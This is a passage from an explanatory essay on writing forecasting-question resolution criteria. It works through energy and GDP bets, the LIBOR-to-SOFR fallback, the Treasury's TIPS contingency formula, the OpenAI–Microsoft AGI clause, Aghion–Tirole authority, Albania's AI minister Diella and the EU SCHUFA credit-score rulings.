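Even the top of the AI experts' range is less than half of Cotra's 20%. Most respondents evidently think AI could outdo people at most kinds of work without being "transformative" by the growth definition. Economists mainly cited the decades that earlier technologies such as electricity took to spread, along with ageing populations, trade wars and limits on energy and chips. These are reasons to expect growth itself to be slow, and few economists seem to have had Trammell's measurement problem in mind. But according to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, some respondents with the highest growth forecasts thought US GDP might stop being a relevant indicator. They wondered whether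 it would include production in space, or whether the United States would still exist.

Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, so the respondents may not be typical, although they reweighted the economists' responses by experience and region. The researchers found that experts disagree about long-run growth mostly because they expect different effects from equally capable AI, and less because they disagree about how capable AI will become. A growth forecast is therefore a poor substitute for a forecast of AI capabilities.

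### Counting energy instead

Riedel suggested measuring dramatic changes directly, for example by energy use. Barnett had already taken a similar approach in a bet with Ted Sanders, which Caplan reproduces. Barnett wins if, by 2043, either inflation-adjusted world output or world primary energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak.

Measuring energy use avoids the index problem because energy can be added up without prices. A terawatt-hour (TWh) in 2045 is the same quantity as one in 2025, whatever people use it for, and new goods need no special treatment. This measure would also capture production that nobody sells.

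The main weakness is efficiency. Energy use equals activity times the energy used per unit of activity. If activity doubles in a year while the energy per unit falls by 40%, energy use rises by only 20% and the question resolves No. This could well happen with AI, since both chips and models are becoming more efficient. But efficiency also makes computing cheaper, and *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, a summary of the agency's report on AI, notes that this may lead people to use so much more computing that total energy use rises.

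To reach the threshold by itself, AI would have to increase its energy use by about 54,000 TWh in a single year. That is 30% of world consumption in 2022, which was 178,899 TWh according to *When will global energy consumption exceed 200 thousand TWh*, a Manifold market that takes its figures from Our World in Data. The International Energy Agency expects renewable generation, with data centres as major customers, to grow by just over 450 TWh by 2035. AI could take over most research, law and government without coming near the threshold. A 30% jump would more likely come from robots building factories and power plants on a huge scale.

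Forecasters seem to agree that this is further off. In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130%* was August 2082. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption* (2024), the estimate was 422,000 TWh, more than twice the 2022 level. But if spread evenly over the five years, that growth would be about 19% a year, too little to resolve the 130% question.

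Primary energy also depends on an accounting convention. It includes the heat power stations lose when they burn fuel, but solar panels burn no fuel, so statisticians count their output in different ways. Some count only the electricity the panels produce. Others use the substitution method, which counts the fuel a power station would have burned to produce the same electricity. Suppose a world runs on 100 units of fossil fuel and adds solar panels that produce 15 units of electricity in a year. Primary energy rises by 15% under the first method. If a typical power station turns 40% of its fuel into electricity, it rises by 15/0.4, or 37.5%, under the substitution method. A question worded only in terms of "primary energy" could therefore resolve either way, as could one worded only in terms of "real GDP".

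Barnett sensibly uses both energy and GDP, since the two measures are likely to become unreliable for different reasons. A question writer who does the same should name the GDP series and the convention for measuring energy, and ask forecasters about each condition separately so that a Yes on one isn't mistaken for a Yes on both.

### Growth for whom?

Another of Caplan's bets, with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, relies on judgment instead of an official data series. Karnofsky wins if it is plausible that inflation-adjusted world output in any year through 2044 was, "conceptually, as opposed to officially", at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to count production that official statistics miss, even though he is judging his own bet.

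Karnofsky's example was AI systems that produce huge amounts for their own purposes, without enriching or attacking humans. He would win the bet in that case, but also if people owned all the machines and chose what they made. Output could quadruple in either world, so no one could tell from the result who was in charge.

Dividing by the human population, as MacAskill and Moll do, doesn't solve this, because GDP per person doesn't measure whether people receive any of the output or have a say in what the economy makes. If machines kept American output steady while the human population fell by 14% in a year, GDP per person would rise by about 16%, and MacAskill's side would win.

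## Contracts that name something which may disappear: LIBOR and the AGI clause

MacAskill and Moll's bet depends on an official series that could end before 2033, in which case an arbiter would decide who wins. Banks and investors faced the same problem with far larger sums in the case of LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from one another. By 2021, the dollar version alone was used to calculate payments on more than $200 trillion of contracts, and regulators were about to end it. Most of the contracts continued because the derivatives industry had agreed beforehand on a replacement and a way to convert to it.

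OpenAI and Microsoft had a harder version of the problem. Under their agreements, some of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed measure. The companies redefined the term, arranged for a panel to judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI and, in April 2026, apparently stopped using the term.

### Loans that banks had stopped making

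Each working day, a panel of banks told LIBOR's administrator what interest rate they thought they would pay to borrow from other banks without collateral. They gave a separate answer for each currency and loan period, from overnight to a year. The administrator threw out the highest and lowest quarter of the answers and averaged the rest. A company with a loan at "three-month dollar LIBOR plus 2%" paid the average for three-month dollar loans, plus two percentage points, for the next three months.

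Banks routinely lent to each other this way when LIBOR began in the 1980s. After the 2008 financial crisis, they made few such loans for periods as long as three months, but the panel still had to submit rates every day, so it relied more and more on judgment. Andrew Bailey, who then ran the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gave an extreme example in a 2017 speech. For one currency and loan period, about a dozen banks had made 15 suitable transactions between them in all of 2016.

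Estimates are also easier to fake than transactions. From 2012, regulators fined Barclays and several other banks because staff had skewed their submissions to profit on trades or to make the bank look healthier. Better supervision could deal with the lying, but honest banks would still be guessing the price of loans that nobody makes. LIBOR had failed in the same way as the signatures at the invented bank, keeping its name and definition while the activity behind it shrank.

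Older contracts did have fallback rules, which required somebody to ask a few large banks for quotes if LIBOR was not published. This is sensible during a computer failure but useless if LIBOR has ended because banks no longer make the loans.

### What set off the switch

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, published new terms in 2020. A firm that signed ISDA's protocol changed its old contracts with every other signatory at once, so signatories didn't have to renegotiate thousands of them one by one.

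Arthur Cox (2020), a law firm, lists the events that trigger the switch to a new rate. The obvious ones are LIBOR ending permanently, or its administrator ceasing to provide it with no successor. For LIBOR alone, ISDA added a trigger that applies when the rate is still published every day but no longer represents the market.

The idea came from regulators. ISDA's *Pre-cessation issues Consultation* recounts that the FCA had suggested firms might want such a trigger. In March 2019 the leaders of a group at the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, encouraged ISDA to ask the market about triggers. Without this trigger, LIBOR could have continued for years with a handful of banks submitting rates, and the contracts would have kept using it.

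A loose test of representativeness would have invited lawsuits, so ISDA tied the trigger to a specific announcement. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2021), the FCA had to state that the rate was, or would become, permanently unrepresentative of its market, and that it was making the announcement to activate the contracts' triggers. Because of the second requirement, a pessimistic remark in a speech couldn't accidentally convert trillions of dollars of contracts.

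The FCA's announcement on 5 March 2021 counted as a trigger event and fixed the terms of conversion for every version of LIBOR, as Clifford Chance's *UK FCA announcement on cessation and loss of representativeness* (2021) explains. The switch came later. *FCA announces the future loss of representativeness for LIBOR benchmarks*, by Brown, Kohler and Froom, gives 31 December 2021 as the last day for most currencies and 30 June 2023 as the last day on which the remaining dollar rates would be representative. Traders in those dollar rates therefore knew the date and terms of conversion more than two years ahead.

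### Converting one rate into another

LIBOR's successor for dollar contracts is SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate. It measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight with US government bonds as collateral, and is based on roughly a trillion dollars of actual loans a day. Bloomberg's *IBOR Fallback Rate Adjustments Rule Book* describes two adjustments that make SOFR a usable substitute.

SOFR is an overnight rate, while a contract may need a rate for three months. The calculation therefore compounds SOFR over the same three months:

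A = (360/D) × [(1 + r₁n₁/360) × (1 + r₂n₂/360) × … − 1]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the SOFR rates on successive business days, n is the number of calendar days for which each rate applies (three over a weekend), and D is the number of days in the period. The result, A, is a yearly rate. Borrowers knew a LIBOR payment at the start of the period, but A depends on rates from during the period, so nobody knows the exact payment until the period is nearly over.

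SOFR is also lower than LIBOR, because a lender with government bonds as collateral takes almost no risk. ISDA's terms add a fixed spread to make up the difference. Mondaq's *Implementation date for ISDA IBOR Fallbacks Protocol approaches* defines this spread as the median difference between LIBOR and compounded SOFR over the five years before the trigger. For three-month dollar LIBOR, the spread is 0.26161 percentage points.

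Suppose a company owes interest on $10 million for a 91-day quarter, and SOFR compounds to a yearly rate of 5%. The full rate is 5% + 0.26161% = 5.26161%, so the company pays

$10,000,000 × 0.0526161 × 91/360 = $133,002

Without the spread, the company would pay $126,389, so the switch would save it about $6,600 a quarter at the expense of whoever receives the payments.

ISDA had a good reason to use the median. In a banking panic, lenders charge banks much more for unsecured loans, so LIBOR rises sharply relative to SOFR. If the gap in five periods is 0.20, 0.24, 0.26, 0.30 and 1.40 points, the average is 0.48 but the median is 0.26. Using the average would have let the panic raise every later payment.

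But the median leaves out the panic entirely. In the terms of the measurement model, ISDA corrected the intercept and assumed that LIBOR and SOFR otherwise move one for one. That assumption is roughly true in calm markets but false in a crisis. Under the fallback, a bank that lent at LIBOR no longer collects more interest when its own borrowing becomes expensive.

Economists also used to watch the gap between LIBOR and overnight rates as a sign of stress in the banking system. If they replaced LIBOR with the fallback rate, the gap over compounded SOFR would always be 0.26161 percentage points, even during a banking crisis. The fallback is a fair way to keep payments going, but it doesn't measure what LIBOR was supposed to measure.

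### Contracts that nobody could easily amend

ISDA's protocol worked for derivatives because each contract has two parties, both usually financial firms. A bond can have thousands of holders, and many bond contracts required all of them to agree to any change in the interest. Under a common fallback clause, a floating-rate bond would keep the last published LIBOR until it matured, which would make its rate fixed. If that last rate was 5.5% and market rates later fell to 2%, the borrower would pay far more than either side had intended.

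Congress dealt with these contracts in the LIBOR Act of 2022, which the Federal Reserve implemented through a rule published in the Federal Register, *Regulations Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2023). If a contract under US law had no workable fallback, a SOFR-based rate with the same fixed spread automatically replaced LIBOR after 30 June 2023. The Act mostly filled gaps and left alone contracts that clearly named another replacement, but it did cancel clauses that relied on polling banks.

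British regulators instead kept the name. Mondaq's *FCA announces dates for LIBOR cessation* describes plans for "synthetic" versions of LIBOR after the panels ended. For dollars, the FCA had the administrator publish a synthetic rate until September 2024, calculated without bank submissions by adding the fixed spread to a forward-looking version of SOFR. The FCA stated that synthetic LIBOR did not represent the old market, but an old loan agreement could still refer to it.

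Synthetic LIBOR also shows why the extra trigger was needed. Three-month dollar LIBOR was still being published in August 2023, so a derivative with only a cessation trigger would not have switched to the fallback. The difference in payments would have been small, because the synthetic rate was calculated from nearly the same components as the fallback. It could have been much larger if the published rate had still depended on guesses from a few reluctant banks.

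### An inflation figure that never came

The US Treasury has also had to plan for the loss of an index. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) are government bonds whose principal rises and falls with the consumer price index (CPI). The Star's *US govt shutdown may prompt first-ever inflation bond workaround* (2025), a Reuters report, puts the TIPS market at $2.1 trillion.

The Treasury's rules cover four contingencies, according to *TIPS fallback plan for first ever missed CPI report*, a note from the investment manager NISA. The broadest applies if the Bureau of Labor Statistics stops publishing the CPI, or if the index is changed, either fundamentally or by law or executive order, in a way "materially adverse" to investors. The Treasury Secretary can then choose an "appropriate alternative index".

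This resembles the LIBOR trigger for a rate that still exists but has stopped being representative. Unlike the FCA, which didn't owe interest on LIBOR contracts, the Treasury owes the money on TIPS. If a new method lowered measured inflation, the Treasury would save money and also judge whether the change was fundamental. It has some reason to be fair, since it has to keep selling bonds to the same investors, but those investors have to rely on its judgment.

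A missing month leaves no room for judgment. If the Bureau hasn't published the CPI for a month M by the end of the following month, the Treasury calculates a substitute from the last available yearly change, under a rule quoted in Tipswatch's *Synthetic calculation results in 0.25% inflation for October* (2025):

CPI(M) = CPI(M−1) × [CPI(M−1) / CPI(M−13)]^(1/12)

The twelfth root turns a year's inflation into an average month's, and the formula adds one such month to the latest figure.

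The Treasury used this formula for the first time after the government shutdown of autumn 2025, which lasted 43 days. The Bureau couldn't collect most October prices and couldn't recover all the data afterwards. It cancelled its October CPI report, having already cancelled the October employment report, as Bloomberg's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025) relates. The index had been 315.301 in September 2024 and 324.800 in September 2025, so the substitute was

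324.800 × (324.800/315.301)^(1/12) = 325.604

In *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities*, the US Treasury announced this number and said it would keep it even if the Bureau later reported an actual October CPI. A final number may be wrong, but investors can trade on it immediately without wondering whether their payments will be revised.

### One month, several answers

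The Dallas Express reports that another $4.5 trillion of inflation derivatives relied on a slightly different fallback, which applies the latest yearly inflation to the index from a year earlier. The October 2024 index was 315.664, so the fallback gives 315.664 × (324.800/315.301) = 325.174.

The two formulas give different results because prices don't rise evenly over the year. The Treasury's formula adds an average month's rise, while the derivatives formula uses the rise from September to October of the previous year, which was small. An investor who held TIPS and hedged them with a derivative therefore had two official values for the same month.

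A forecasting question or prediction market on October inflation would have needed a rule of its own, because the Treasury's number settles only the Treasury's payments. Suppose the question was whether prices in October 2025 would be more than 3.0% higher than a year earlier, rounded to one decimal place. Three reasonable substitutes give three different rates:

| Substitute for October 2025 | Index | Yearly inflation |
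|---|---|---|
| Treasury formula | 325.604 | 3.1% |
| Derivatives formula | 325.174 | 3.0% |
| Halfway between September and November | 324.461 | 2.8% |

The question resolves Yes with the Treasury's substitute and No with the others. An administrator who looked for a "functional equivalent" after the event, as Metaculus does by default, would in effect be deciding which forecasters won. Closing the question as Ambiguous would be fairer to forecasters who had read the criteria closely. The question's author could have avoided the choice by copying either formula into the question beforehand.

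The halfway figure uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' November index of 324.122, which is probably too low. The Bureau carried September prices for most goods and services forward into October. It carried rents forward from April, which left the rent indexes unchanged for October. The index could reflect current goods prices again as soon as the Bureau collected them in November. But the Bureau visits each group of rented homes only every six months, so the missing October rise in rents probably held the index down until the following spring.

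TIPS investors could tolerate a poor estimate of October's CPI better than forecasters could. A TIPS payment depends on the CPI from about three months earlier. October's number mattered for payments in December and January, but by 1 February 2026 the calculation used November's instead. Later figures correct a bond's principal, but a forecasting question about October resolves only once.

### OpenAI's right to declare AGI

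Lawyers can write a formula to replace a missing price index because they know what the index would have looked like. OpenAI and Microsoft had no such guide when they tied their contract to AGI, because AGI had never existed.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with a new for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the AGI clause's wording from then on. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

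OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been attained, and the company's licences and other commercial terms with Microsoft did not cover AGI, according to an OpenAI web page quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* notes that Microsoft also couldn't pursue AGI without OpenAI. The clause let a nonprofit take an investor's money without giving the investor the most powerful technology.

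Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that this was probably an easy concession in 2019, when AGI seemed remote. As AI improved, the definition's vagueness became a serious problem. It's unclear whether a system has to be in use before it "outperforms" anyone, or what happens if laws keep it out of some jobs. Like the AI Impacts survey, the definition also doesn't specify whether the humans in the comparison have AI tools themselves.

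### A definition in dollars

A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a profit threshold. Willison quotes a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems "have the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, a total of about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* treats this threshold as an addition to the old definition, so a system would still have to outperform humans at most valuable work.

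Investors would have liked the $100 billion threshold, because OpenAI couldn't have cut Microsoft off until it had a system able to earn roughly what the early investors hoped for. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 in which Microsoft aimed for that return on about $13 billion.

Other industries seem to have found the same solution. Reuters compares AGI with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster such as a hurricane causes enough damage. Vague early contracts led to disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a hurricane in 2008. Newer bonds tend to use something observable, such as wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, biotechnology companies often tie payments for an experimental drug to its approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

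But $100 billion of profit is a poor indicator of AGI, whereas wind speed is a decent indicator of hurricane damage. A company could earn that much from advertising and a popular chatbot, or build AGI and earn nothing because competitors had built it too. The threshold also wasn't really observable, because it referred to the *ability* to generate profits. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect a yearly profit until 2029. If it had declared AGI before then, both sides would have been arguing about a financial forecast.

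### The panel and its short life

Microsoft and OpenAI changed the arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). The outcome mattered much less than before, because Microsoft would keep its licence to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI.

When OpenAI (2026) announced new investors in February 2026, it published a joint statement confirming that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment under which revenue payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause is dead. That seems right, although the announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel.

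| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |

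The revenue terms now depend on a date and a sum of money, which both companies can check. Reuters reports that Altman had already told CNBC earlier in the year that OpenAI was no longer making deals that end at AGI, because he considered AGI a "near-term thing".

### When the judge has money at stake

GeekWire puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $20 billion, and Reuters reports that about 20% of revenue went to Microsoft. A verified declaration of AGI would have saved OpenAI roughly $4 billion a year.

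Suppose that a declaration the panel rejected would have cost OpenAI $1 billion in legal fees and lost credibility (an invented figure), while one it accepted would have saved a single year's payments. If the chance of acceptance is p, declaring is worthwhile on average when

p × 4 > (1 − p) × 1

which means whenever p is above 20%. If revenue doubles, the saving becomes $8 billion and the threshold falls to 11%. OpenAI would have had reason to declare AGI on weaker evidence simply because it was selling more subscriptions. Microsoft, which stood to lose the same money, had every reason to argue that the same system wasn't AGI.

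OpenAI never made such a declaration, even though for six years its board could have done so without a panel. Altman did say in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed, but only on a podcast. The best explanation may be that OpenAI needed Microsoft for other things. Court documents that GeekWire examined show that Microsoft had an effective veto over major changes to OpenAI's structure, including the conversion to a more conventional company that OpenAI wanted in 2025. Using the clause against Microsoft would have put that conversion at risk.

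The documents also suggest that the board was less independent than it looked on paper. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but in November 2023, while the directors who had fired Altman were negotiating his return, he sent Microsoft's executives the names of possible new directors. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered "No" to one, and a colleague objected strongly to another. The new directors would have the formal right to end much of Microsoft's access by declaring AGI, so Microsoft had some control over who would hold that right, even though it didn't choose the board.

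The panel would have reduced the problem of self-interest without removing it. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* notes that the companies disclosed neither the panel's members nor its criteria. The IPKat's *Vow renewal in Silicon Valley* (2026), a comment on an intellectual property law blog, objects that a private process with no public accountability would decide how long the rights lasted. As Microsoft described it, the panel also acted only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could block a premature declaration but had no power over a delay.

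The April 2026 contract amendment changed what a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would indicate, which is a problem for a forecaster using such a declaration as a milestone. Take the question "Will OpenAI declare that it has achieved AGI before 2028?" Its wording stayed the same, but a Yes could have been worth billions of dollars a year to OpenAI before the amendment and was worth much less afterwards. The same system might therefore lead to a declaration under the old terms and none under the new ones. Some financial incentive may remain, since Reuters cites a report that part of Amazon's investment could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI.

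### Why LIBOR was easier to replace

The FCA could credibly announce the end of LIBOR because it supervised the benchmark and didn't stand to gain from any particular contract. Besides a neutral judge, the solution relied on a measurable successor, SOFR, and five years of data on both rates, or about 1,250 pairs of observations for each loan period. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York began publishing SOFR only in 2018, so about two of the five years relied on figures it had reconstructed from earlier transactions. The data were still enough to estimate a typical gap between the rates, much as statisticians use an overlap period to build a crosswalk between occupational codes.

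Nobody could do this for AGI. Finding the level of profit that corresponds to AGI would require cases in which somebody had observed both, and in 2023 there were none, so even an honest panel would have had nothing to compare with. The $100 billion figure came from what investors were owed, and it had no more connection to AI's abilities than $10 billion or $1 trillion would have had.

The companies could have written a list of tests into the contract in 2019, in the spirit of the catastrophe bonds. The list would have been easier to check, but it would probably have aged badly, as the list in the Metaculus question on weakly general AI did. Calendar dates don't have this problem and are adequate for dividing revenue.

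However, they don't serve the clause's original purpose, which was to let a nonprofit board decide what happens to AGI. OpenAI's mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but the current version of *Our structure*, the company's governance page, doesn't state who decides when AGI has arrived. It does state that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

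## Ministers, directors and credit officers: who holds the role and who decides

The OpenAI Foundation's right to replace the company's directors gives it formal control, but how much that right matters depends partly on whether the people who hold it know enough about the company to disagree with its managers. Ministers, boards and loan officers are often in the same position, and AI makes this more common by giving them cheap expert advice on almost anything.

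Legal systems differ widely in how they treat the gap between holding a role and controlling its decisions. Albania gave an AI system the title of minister, but no one has shown that it has any decisions to make. The European Union's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as a decision even if a bank makes the formal decision later. British company law imposes some of a director's duties on people who are not on the board but whose instructions the board habitually follows.

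### Why a superior follows a subordinate

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior and a subordinate who have to choose one of several projects. The superior has formal authority, so she can always overrule him. But the projects look alike until somebody investigates them, and at least one would be very costly. If she hasn't learned which is which, her own choice could turn out much worse than his, so she does best to approve whatever he proposes, which gives him real authority.

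Let B be what the superior gains from her favourite project and E the probability that she learns enough to pick it out. Let e be the probability that the subordinate learns enough to propose his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α (alpha), between 0 and 1, measures how well his interests match hers. If investigating costs her g(E), her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

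If she is informed, she gets B. If not, she approves his proposal, provided he has one. Investigating therefore gains her only the difference between B and what she would have got by following him, and she keeps at it until

(1 − αe)·B = g′(E)

where g′(E) is the cost of a little more investigation. The left side shrinks as e or α rises, so the better her adviser, the less reason she has to check.

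As an example with invented numbers, let B be 100 and g(E) be 50E², so the condition becomes E = 1 − αe. Suppose α is 0.8, meaning that she and her adviser prefer the same project 80% of the time. Suppose also that a human adviser has a proposal half the time and an AI adviser has one 95% of the time.

| | Human adviser | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the adviser is informed (e) | 50% | 95% |
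| Chance that the superior is informed (E) | 60% | 24% |
| Her expected payoff | 58 | 79 |
| Share of proposals she overrules | 12% | 5% |

With the AI adviser, she decides for herself much less often, and she is better off. Nobody has taken her authority away, so a forecaster has no dispute or rule change to notice.

In the full model, the subordinate also works harder when his superior interferes less, so making information easier to get shifts real authority to him in two ways. Overload and urgency also shift authority to subordinates. A superior with too many subordinates can't investigate each proposal, and one who has to decide quickly is more likely to approve without checking. AI could easily cause both by sending an official more proposals than she can read while her competitors act on theirs immediately.

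The model assumes that the superior knows α. An official who overestimates how closely an AI system's aims match her own will check too little, and checking is the main way she could discover her mistake.

### Albania's AI minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the Albanian government's online portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join the cabinet and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Brussels Signal (2025) reported that ministries would lose the power to choose the winners of tenders step by step.

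Diella's legal position was much more modest. On 12 September, President Bajram Begaj signed a decree appointing Rama as prime minister. Article 2 made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of Diella. Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* translates Diella's title as a ministry, while The Independent translates it as a "Virtual Minister". Begaj then appointed 16 ministers, all of them people. When journalists asked him whether Diella's role violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling it a ministerial post, according to Newsday (2025).

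Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person (DW, *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister*, 2025). Diella nevertheless addressed parliament by video on 18 September, saying "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". Opposition members protested and walked out. Semini (2025) reported that the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes out of 140.

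So Rama was formally responsible. A month later, DW found no evidence that Diella decided anything, and an IT specialist it interviewed called Diella "just a chatbot". The government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision.

Enio Kaso, AKSHI's director of AI, gives a more specific account, quoted in DESIblitz. He says Diella is meant to help officials draft terms of reference, set eligibility criteria and price ceilings, and verify documents, with a human expert signing off on its recommendations at each stage. Even these functions may have been planned rather than in use. In June 2026, an official of Albania's Public Procurement Agency told a meeting that the agency planned to use AI to estimate contract values, draft specifications, evaluate bids and handle complaints. European Movement in Albania's *Working Group for Chapter 5* (2026), which summarises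 the meeting, describes these uses as expected rather than under way.

Their legal basis is a law that came into force in March 2024, a year and a half before Diella's promotion. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) criticises that law for allowing AI in procurement without making clear who is accountable for it.

During Diella's first year, the actor Anila Bisha sued the government, saying she had never agreed to lend Diella her face and voice, according to Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*. Prosecutors also investigated 19 tenders at AKSHI, worth up to about €59 million. They allege that officials chose winners in advance and that a criminal group threatened competitors, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). AKSHI's former director and her deputy were placed under house arrest. The agency, which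 had built the anti-corruption minister, was under investigation by September 2026, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Rama still presented Diella to the United Nations General Assembly that month, in a speech covered by Zëri's *Rama* (2026).

Aghion and Tirole suggest finding out who has real authority by looking at whom people court. If the prosecutors are right, the businessmen who wanted AKSHI's contracts tried to influence its senior officials, which suggests that a bidder would expect those officials to make the decisions. The case doesn't show whether Diella has real authority, since nobody has shown that Diella had any part in those tenders.

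### Will an AI hold a cabinet post?

Someone worried about AI taking over government might well have asked this in 2024. It sounds dramatic, and reporters would be sure to notice. Whether Diella settles it depends on the resolution criteria:

| The question resolves Yes if… | Result for Diella |
|---|---|
| Major news outlets report that a government has named an AI system a minister | Yes |
| The government's own website lists an AI system as a minister | Yes |
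| An AI system is among the ministers the head of state appoints | No |
| An AI system makes a minister's decisions without a human sign-off | No evidence that it does |

The law firm McCarthy Tétrault (2025) notes that the prime minister's website, the one in the second row, lists Diella as "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence". Many question writers would have chosen one of the first two criteria because they are easy to check. Both would have resolved Yes within months, although Albanian officials kept all their powers. In the measurement model's terms, the indicator reached its maximum while the construct stayed near zero.

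A prime minister can also award such a title easily. Diella drew worldwide attention, and a professor quoted by DW thinks it also distracted the opposition from a disputed election. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* dates campaigns to put AI in politics back to at least 2017. Other governments could copy Albania, so a second or third AI minister would be evidence of governments seeking publicity more than of AI having control.

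The cabinet question could also miss a real transfer of control. If Albania's new procurement system went into service in 2028, AI scored every bid, and busy officials signed whatever it ranked first, control over billions of euros would shift without a formal appointment, years after the question had resolved. A forecaster who cares about control would learn more from the system's start date than from the list of ministers.

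### When a credit score is a decision

Albania changed a title without changing who had control. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union took almost the opposite approach in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. It looked beyond the bank that formally made the decision to the score on which the decision was based.

SCHUFA sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. After a lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrets. It argued that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

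The argument mattered because Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only in a few situations, such as when the person explicitly consents. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores.

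The judges wanted to close a gap that would have left the applicant without an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Court attached the legal duties to real authority.

A court can also redefine a forecasting indicator overnight. Suppose software alone grants or refuses 20% of a country's loans, and officers decide the other 80% but draw strongly on an agency's score for 50% of all loans. A forecasting question about the share of loans involving a solely automated decision could have resolved at 20% the day before the ruling and 70% the day after, without any change in how anyone lends.

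The Court went further in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula was not enough. If a company claims trade secrecy, it has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

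### Proving that somebody relied on the score

A company can stay outside Article 22 by having a person meaningfully involved in the decision. In guidelines finalised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities say this person should consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in April 2023 to drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber's staff reviewed such cases, but the court thought their involvement was little more than symbolic.

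A reviewer's authority and competence are fairly easy to document. It is much harder to show whether the reviewer used them, because the signature looks the same either way, as at the invented bank. Since the SCHUFA ruling, banks also have a reason to add notes about other factors to their files, whether or not those factors affected the decision.

Statistics can sometimes be better evidence than the notes. Suppose a bank has a guideline that scores below 500 are poor. Applicants who score 499 and 500 are practically identical, so careful officers should treat them about the same. If the bank refuses 90% of applicants at 499 and 30% at 500, the score is clearly driving its decisions. The absence of a jump is weaker evidence that the score isn't driving them, because officers could follow it closely without using a cutoff.

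This test needs data on thousands of decisions, which the bank has but an applicant with a single refusal letter does not. A forecasting question that depends on whether lenders "draw strongly" on scores would be hard to resolve for the same reason, unless a regulator collected and published the data.

### Shadow directors

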